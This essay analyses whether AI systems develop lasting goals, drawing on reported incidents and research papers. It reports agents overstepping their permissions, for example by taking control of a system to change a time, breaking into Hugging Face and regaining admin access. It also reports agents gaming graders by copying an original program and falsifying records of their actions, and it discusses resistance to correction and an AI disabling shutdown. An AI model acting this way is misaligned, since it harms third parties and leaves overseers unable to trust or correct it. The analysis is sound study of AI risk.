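OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found earlier forms of the same behavior. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time and also received a reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the internal research model. A review of the same kind found a sharp rise in more serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents.

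These agents had different goals. One was trying to get a copy of some software, and another was trying to make a time appear on a web page. But when they couldn't get a result by the permitted route, they all explored their surroundings for another. This fits the earlier expectation that whatever helps earn reward in almost every task is most likely to become part of the weights. It is good evidence of a lasting habit, but it gives no sign of a lasting preference about the world.

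Such a habit can be as dangerous as a goal in some respects, since every copy of the model shares it. But an AI with only the habit has no reason to hide it from developers who want to train it away. The agents' deception is mostly consistent with this. They put great effort into falsifying records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. When the agents reasoned about this, they focused on the automated grader. They seldom considered how to deceive people, and the clearest examples of them doing so concerned Hugging Face rather than their developers.

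OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym can fall by more than a factor of 100 when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. If the agents had wanted access to those systems regardless of their task, we wouldn't expect different instructions to make so much difference. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, and it calls its experiments preliminary. A deceptive AI might also behave better in a setting that looked like ordinary use.

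A later event shows how harm can persist even when no goal does. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. The later agents only had to find the material useful. They didn't need to share the earlier agents' aims, nor did the earlier agents need to care what happened on July 19. A company investigating such a case can easily mistake a series of short-lived agents for a single persistent intruder.

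### What the investigation leaves open

There is almost no evidence from the end of the agents' tasks, where it would have been most useful. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. So we don't know what those agents would have done after submitting their answers, or whether they would have used their access for anything else.

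The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Answers to the last two could show whether the agents' goals were lasting or limited to the task. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model themselves, so they couldn't give it a different task and see what changed. OpenAI's report covers some of the training history, but the investigators didn't check its claims.

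They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They say they can't rule out that it lied. This matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a model that shared the agents' motives would be least reliable on that question.

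A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and that it gave them much more data than they had at first. The complaint is a stronger objection to the choice of questions than to the investigators' answers.

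The task-goal explanation is still not reassuring. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days against a company that had nothing to do with their test, and we can explain nearly all of what they did without assuming they had a lasting goal. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot.

### Do models fail consistently?

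An AI with a lasting goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behavior differs from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose wrong answers cancel out on average.

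Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. On all of these, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

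The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as incoherent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

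Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against assuming that longer reasoning makes an AI more single-minded. But variance between attempts isn't the same as aimlessness within an attempt. Suppose the server AI disables the shutdown command on a fraction p of weekends, and score each weekend 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The right score is always 0, so

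bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), and total error = p.

The error-incoherence is then 1 − p. If the AI disables the command on one weekend in ten, 90% of its error counts as variance, even if it plans carefully each time. At nine weekends in ten, the share falls to 10%. A rare but well-organized attack therefore counts as incoherent under this measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and if only a few attempts at each task ended in an attack, most of the harm would also count as variance.

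Consistent errors don't show that a model has a goal either. A model that has learned something false about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time, even if it has no goal.

The paper points to another limit. Its tasks have clear right answers, and its authors think training rewarded roughly what they were measuring. If developers reward the wrong thing, the authors expect that mistake to cause most of the remaining error as models improve. OpenAI's account of its training describes such a case, in which agents repeatedly earned reward by cheating. We can't use results from well-specified tasks to predict that these agents would fail at random.

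Random errors also shrink when somebody corrects them. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If an error of 1 consists of 0.2 bias² and 0.8 variance, averaging eight attempts leaves 0.2 bias² and 0.1 variance, so the incoherent share drops from 80% to about a third. Hägele and colleagues doubt that averaging would work for actions in the world, which are usually irreversible. But the agents on the message board found partial substitutes. They repeated each other's experiments, kept backups of their notes and corrected false theories. A group may therefore stay on task for longer than its members could alone, which tests on single models wouldn't reveal.

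Most importantly, the study examines each task separately. It doesn't test whether errors in different tasks push toward the same outcome, so it could miss a model's lasting goal.

### Are consistent answers a goal?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to looking for an outcome that models always favor. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose the event they would prefer from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

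They then tried to fit a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If one outcome's average is 1 higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose it about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more the answers look like those of an agent with a single scale of value.

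The preferences of larger models fit a utility function better. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed circles, like the pizza customer's, less often. A model that chose between outcomes by tossing a coin would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and they report troubling examples, including models that valued AIs above people.

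This need not conflict with the finding that larger models don't become consistently more coherent. Choosing a letter is a short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. A model can rank outcomes reliably when someone asks for one letter and still respond unpredictably when it has to reason at length about being switched off.

The results challenge the view that language models have no stable preferences to report. They also weaken one reply to the original argument, since the stated preferences of large models look more like a maximizer's than critics might have guessed. But the design can't show that preferences are complete in the sense that matters to Thornley, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will name one even if it has no preference. Decisiveness is only a rough substitute for his test, which improves one option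 slightly to see whether the model then prefers it.

A system can give consistent answers without pursuing a goal. Anything that ranks outcomes by a single feature will avoid circular rankings. A program that listed cities by average temperature would never put Oslo above Cairo, Cairo above Rome and Rome above Oslo, but it does nothing to make any city warmer. Likewise, a language model might rank events by how a typical well-meaning writer would describe them. Its answers would be stable and fit a utility function, but they might have no effect on how it repairs software or maintains servers.

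Plan search connects such a ranking to behavior when an AI uses the ranking to choose its actions. The survey gives the models no actions to choose among, no obstacles and no task that their preferences could interfere with. So it doesn't test any of the three predictions in the table, although it could help researchers set up a test. They could pick one outcome that a model ranks very highly and one that it ranks near the middle, then give the model ordinary jobs in which it could promote either outcome by doing slightly worse work. If the model sacrificed quality equally often for both, its errors would probably be unrelated to the ranking. If it did so mainly for the highly ranked outcome, across many unrelated jobs and without being told to, that would be much better evidence of a lasting goal.

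The researchers would also need to vary how closely people seemed to be watching, and to leave the model running with access to its tools after it finished each job, when an AI with only task goals should have nothing left to do.

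## Is the restatement a clarification or a retreat?

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that capable planning can be dangerous, but almost no evidence that AI will acquire a lasting goal. Some critics suspect that people who warn about AI defend a modest claim like the first when challenged and rely on a much bolder one the rest of the time. Such a position is called a motte-and-bailey doctrine.

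### The castle and the charge

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the motte-and-bailey doctrine after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land protected by little more than a ditch, and the motte is a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. People live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when attackers press hard, and return once the attackers give up. A doctrine works like this when its supporters want its bold claims but can defend only its modest ones. One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who made exciting claims about truth and power but also redefined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements. The claims are easy to defend under that definition, but they are no longer about truth.

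The modest claim about AI is that capable planning can be dangerous. The bold claim is that advanced AI will by default pursue one alien goal without limit. Suppose a campaigner tells newspaper readers that AI will almost certainly turn the planet into something worthless. A philosopher objects that nobody has shown that AI will maximize anything, and the campaigner replies that the argument depends only on capable planning. The charge of retreat fits him if he repeats the newspaper claim a week later as though this reply had defended it.

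*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly makes the charge of retreat, but about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It says that AI-risk advocates "tend to equivocate between two or even three different forms" of the thesis. The weakest form, which the post calls the motte, or easily defended position, is that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any goal. A stronger form is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and the strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI is almost certain to be incompatible with human life. According to the post, arguments for the weakest form give almost no support to the other two.

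The post's writer ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small and too sensitive to wording to show how common the confusion is. The post gives better evidence from published work, including a paper on global catastrophes that calls an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom for the claim. The writer doesn't think Bostrom meant to mislead anyone.

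The LessWrong writer who described the law-abiding trading AI comes closer to the charge about maximizers. He thinks the expected-utility argument has little force and that people often use it in place of more realistic concerns, such as which AIs are easiest to train or most profitable to deploy. He would rather they argued for those concerns directly, but he says he doesn't know how common the expected-utility argument still is.

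### Two nearby charges

A motte-and-bailey defender retreats to a modest claim when challenged, then later goes back to the bold one. It's easy to confuse this with changing an argument after losing. Someone who replaces a bad argument with a better one has done nothing wrong, provided they also reconsider the conclusion.

Another charge is that defenders use "goal-directed" in two senses. Grace doubts that the goal-directedness favored by economic pressure, training or coherence arguments is the same as the "zealous drive to control the universe" that would make most goals disastrous. The distinction matters because, as Grace (2021) pointed out, a concept that fits all behavior can't imply a serious risk. "Planning" can be similarly ambiguous. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* treats planning in the service of lasting goals as a basic assumption of takeover stories, but a reader who sees only "the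 AI will plan" may think the claim is trivially true.

Shackel distinguishes equivocation from the motte-and-bailey doctrine in a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. Equivocation means changing a term's meaning partway through an argument, which someone can do sincerely and without retreating. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, and it need not depend on an ambiguous word.

Defenders can avoid the equivocation by adding a premise. In one reconstruction, AI will have goals in a weak sense, anything with such goals has reason to turn itself into a maximizer, and so AI will come to have goals in the strong sense. This argument is valid, but the added premise assumes a pressure toward coherence that is disputed and whose strength nobody knows.

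### Which version came first?

The record is mixed on whether defenders began to talk about planning only after Shah's criticism in 2018. If they did, the restatement would look like a retreat.

| Date | What happened | What the argument relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky describes the Outcome Pump, which harms its user without having a mind | Selection of outcomes |
| 2008 | Omohundro argues that AIs will remove their own irrationalities | Maximizing |
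| 2012 | Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Mostly planning |
| 2012 | Yudkowsky replies to the proposal for tools that only display plans | Planning |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky argues that agents which avoid exploitation act as utility maximizers | Maximizing |
| 2018 | Shah objects that all behavior maximizes some utility function | (criticism) |
| March 2021 | Grace defends a pressure toward goal-directedness | Pressure toward maximizing |
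| September 2021 | Yudkowsky tells Ngo that the problems look like search problems | Planning, with the maximizer as an ideal |
| 2022 | A LessWrong writer asks why people still focus on maximizers | (criticism) |
| 2023 | Thornley attacks the coherence theorems, and Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random | (criticism); planning |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares judge "wanting" by behavior | Persistent pursuit of results |
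| 2026 | Amodei says that pessimists assume a single narrow goal | (criticism) |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both using planning versions years before Shah wrote, so they didn't invent them in response to him. But they didn't claim in those early versions that the whole argument would survive without a maximizer, and Yudkowsky was still arguing for coherence in 2017. Opinion on LessWrong changed more clearly. One commenter recalled that people there used to assume an AI would maximize a utility function, because that seemed a safe assumption whatever the AI's design. Many of them later rejected the argument or found it empty.

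The dates are evidence against the charge that defenders changed their argument after losing, at least for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But finding both versions in use from the start is what we would expect from a motte and bailey as well as from a clarification, because a defender who moves back and forth between two claims needs both to be available at once.

Other parts of the case for worrying about AI changed too. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, while Christiano and Grace later worried about misaligned goals without assuming such a jump. He thought it would help to know which arguments motivate people. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo offered three possible explanations for such shifts. One was that only the emphasis had changed, because readers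 had misunderstood the original arguments or proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs. He thought the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he doubted that any one explanation accounted for most of the change.

### Did the conclusion weaken with the premise?

A weaker premise is more likely to be true but usually supports less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will be a maximizer and a 90% chance that a maximizer would cause a catastrophe. This makes the risk from maximizers 45%. They then realize that another 45% of the probability belongs to capable planners that don't maximize. If q is the chance that such a planner would cause a catastrophe, the total risk is

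0.5 × 0.9 + 0.45 × q.

If q is 10%, the total is about 50%, and if q is 90%, it is about 86%. So the restatement doesn't oblige anyone to lower their overall estimate, but they need a separate argument for q and can't just carry over the 90% from the maximizer.

A critic at Econlib (2016) made a related complaint before Shah did. Replying to Yudkowsky, he wrote that AI's not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible.

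Some writers have matched their conclusions to the weaker premise. Carlsmith, whose version of the argument is about agents, estimated the risk at about 5% and later at more than 10%. The LessWrong writer who questioned the focus on maximizers in 2022 expected people to lose power to AI, perhaps slowly and through competition, but didn't expect extinction in the near term. One of the defenders in that exchange agreed that he would worry less if dangerous consequentialist AI was unlikely to arise naturally.

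Others kept the strong conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares state it in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) predicts that, unless someone invents new techniques, ASI will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it and won't care who lives or dies. A defender of this view argued that the prediction doesn't require the AI to be a perfect consequentialist, because an AI that plans can make mistakes and still be callous.

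That reply is correct about mistakes, but q still needs an argument. Imperfect planning makes an AI neither kind nor callous. Still, someone who argues openly from planning to a frightening conclusion isn't retreating, so even if the argument is weak, it isn't a motte and bailey.

### Do the conclusions still need a maximizer?

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that resistance to correction is contained in facts about which actions would lead to more paperclips. This supports the modest conclusion that many effective plans involve stopping people from interfering. Defenders go on to conclude that corrigibility is unnatural, meaning that a capable mind will tend not to acquire a willingness to be corrected, or will tend to lose it. That bolder conclusion also requires assuming that capable planners care about little except outcomes, which Byrnes's paperclip maker was meant to call into question.

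Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism also relies on the older picture. He argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but doesn't correct its utility function in the same way. Many utility functions would be stable when the AI reflected on them, and training can't favor one over another if they produce the same behavior. The point about training holds for any kind of mind. But the idea that an AI settles into one of many stable utility functions assumes something close to a maximizer.

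One critic thought this kind of reasoning was circular because defenders start from the premise that goals are by default unlimited and concerned only with outcomes, then conclude that it is very hard to give an AI any other kind of goal. He said that good arguments for the importance of the coherence theorems would break the circle, but that nobody had answered the criticisms of those arguments.

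The dispute over Amodei's essay shows how much can depend on maximizing. Amodei had complained that pessimists assume an AI with a single narrow goal. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 blog response to the essay, quotes Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky says he talked about an AI that wants one thing because this is "just easier to explain", and that an AI with a hundred desires would give exactly the same results. In his example, each term of the AI's utility function approaches a limit at its own rate.

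We can check this with two desires. Let p and s be the amounts of matter that an AI spends on paperclips and staples, and let

U = (1 − e^(−p)) + (1 − e^(−s/1,000)).

Each part approaches 1 as the AI devotes more matter to it, but the staples part does so much more slowly. A maximizer with a million units of matter would use about 1,006 for paperclips and 998,994 for staples. It would use everything and appear to maximize only staples, as Yudkowsky predicts.

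But an AI that aimed for only 99% of each limit would need about 4,610 units, less than half a percent of the total. All the remaining matter could raise its utility by at most 0.02, so a penalty of 0.05 for taking matter that people need would stop even the maximizer from seizing it. Yudkowsky's reply therefore addresses the number of goals but not Amodei's other complaint, that pessimists assume a clean pursuit of results. The reader who quoted him considered this "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption. If so, the conclusion depends on the arguments against limits and side constraints, which having many goals doesn't strengthen.

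### "A distraction" or worse

The LessWrong writer who raised the question in 2022 didn't think AI was safe. He accepted that goal-directed systems tend to seek power and that competition could favor those that do. But he denied that the danger came from expected-utility maximizers, for several reasons:

- Humans pursue goals without being maximizers, and evolution, which produced them, hasn't produced a maximizer.
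- What an agent trained by reinforcement learning values may depend on its situation, so it may have no fixed ranking of outcomes.
- Nobody knows a training method that reliably produces a maximizer.
- The most useful AI systems weren't agents at all. (This was a fair description in 2022, but companies now sell many agents.)

He concluded that discussing maximizers in particular was somewhere "between being a distraction and being actively harmful". It takes attention away from more likely dangers, and people who notice that an argument is bad may reasonably doubt its conclusion more. In a later post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, he wrote that the focus on strongly coherent systems had probably "set the field back a bit".

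His readers defended the maximizer in different ways. One said that researchers overuse it because they have no good mathematics for goal-directed systems that are weaker than maximizers. Another said that an agent gets its abilities from choosing actions by their consequences, and that utility maximization captures the essence of this. A third argued that maximizers are the simpler case, and that if we can't make even them safe, we shouldn't expect to do better with agents we can assume less about. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself will settle on a design it doesn't want to change, and that maximizing expected utility was the least obviously unstable design he knew of.

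Another reader began to explain that he used "maximizer" as shorthand for whatever decision procedure a very capable AI turns out to use, but then searched his own writing and found no cases of this. He asked for recent examples of anyone arguing for AI risk from utility maximization. The original writer had cited a tweet by Bensinger, but admitted that others thought he had misread it. So part of the 2022 criticism may have targeted a position few people still held in that form.

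### False in detail, right about what matters?

The defenders' best reply is that an idealized model can be wrong about most details and still capture the features that determine the result. Astronomers, for example, can treat a planet as a single point when they calculate its orbit. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his comparison to the Carnot engine.

But somebody has to show that the neglected details don't matter for the question at hand. An astronomer can calculate how little a planet's size affects its orbit, but treating the planet as a point doesn't work for predicting its weather. One critic compares designing AI in terms of utilities to designing an artificial liver from the health score a hospital uses to decide whom to treat. The score may be good for allocating treatment, but it contains no information about how a liver works.

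For AI, it matters whether the planner has side constraints and how much it gains from taking more resources. A maximizer is a good model of a planner that has no such constraints and always gains from more resources. We can't use the model to find out whether real planners will be like that, because it leaves out constraints and limits on those gains.

The claim that maximizers are the simpler case has a similar weakness, because an idealization can make a problem harder. For example, Cullen and colleagues made progress on the shutdown problem by dropping one of the idealizing assumptions, that preferences are complete.

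Some critics deny that the maximizer is even the right ideal. Wentworth has described agents made up of several subagents, which nobody can exploit although no single utility function describes them. Another participant in the 2022 exchange argued that the case for the independence axiom takes for granted that an agent stops caring about possibilities it has ruled out. The usual counterexample involves a reliable predictor who tosses a coin:

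- If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50.
- If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $50. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that sticks to the better policy therefore pays even after seeing tails. This seems to violate independence, because the agent prefers keeping the money to paying when it compares those two outcomes alone, yet prefers the gamble that includes paying. However, the axiom requires the two gambles to share a common part, and they don't, because the prize after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

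Others replied that such an agent can still maximize expected utility over whole policies. The critic agreed, and claimed only that it doesn't have to. His objection is also no reason for optimism about AI. When asked whether he expected learned systems to reason this way, he said probably not by the time "we lose all control".

### Several routes to one conclusion

Defenders can also say that losing one argument isn't a retreat, because they have several. Ngo counted at least six serious arguments for working on AI safety and noted that one could believe any of them without the others. Defenders also have more than one argument for coherence. A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. If one version keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, both waste resources. They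 would do better to merge into a single agent that pursues a compromise. This argument doesn't rely on money pumps, but it does assume that both Alices care about outcomes beyond the next full moon. A server AI whose goal is uptime this weekend and something else next weekend has no such reason to merge its goals.

Having several arguments for a conclusion makes it more probable only to the extent that the arguments are independent. If four independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If instead all four need the same premise, which has a 30% chance of being true, and each independently has a 50% chance of working when it is true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 28%. Adding more arguments that need this premise cannot raise the chance above 30%.

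The plan, cognition and agent versions all assume that the planner's interest in results will override its side constraints. They are separate arguments that planning can be dangerous, but this shared assumption makes them much less separate as arguments that AI will by default pursue something without limit.

### Whom does the charge fit?

Shackel rejects the defense that different people hold the motte and the bailey. He thinks that if they declare allegiance to one doctrine, we can criticize them for letting some members make bold claims while others defend only the cautious ones. But people who worry about AI don't share such a doctrine. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree in print about how likely a catastrophe is and why, so we can't hold Carlsmith responsible for Yudkowsky's confidence. The criticism does apply to someone who cites Carlsmith's cautious premises to argue that catastrophe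 is nearly certain.

The charge of retreat doesn't fit Bostrom's 2012 paper, which distinguished what is possible from what is likely and argued separately, though briefly, for what is likely. Omohundro argued openly that AI systems would become utility maximizers and never replaced that claim with a weaker one. Carlsmith weakened his conclusion along with his premises.

Yudkowsky is a harder case because he has kept a very strong conclusion while describing the danger in several ways, and critics can reasonably find this frustrating. But he kept the maximizer as his ideal in his conversations with Ngo, so he was defending the bold claim rather than retreating to the modest one. Bensinger did much the same in his reply to the commenter who suspected him of assuming a maximizer. Both need a better argument that powerful planners behave like maximizers.

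Mowshowitz comes closest to the pattern. Replying to Amodei, he denies that the argument assumes a single goal or even consequentialism, since a virtuous or rule-following AI would also see the value of power. Within a few paragraphs, he says we should expect a sufficiently advanced AI to get over its psychological complexity and "effectively act optimally". He openly brings the assumption back as a prediction, and supports it by saying that humans do the same when they become advanced enough in some area. But experts often get better by relying on trained habits, so their skill is weak evidence that an AI would shed everything except the pursuit of results.
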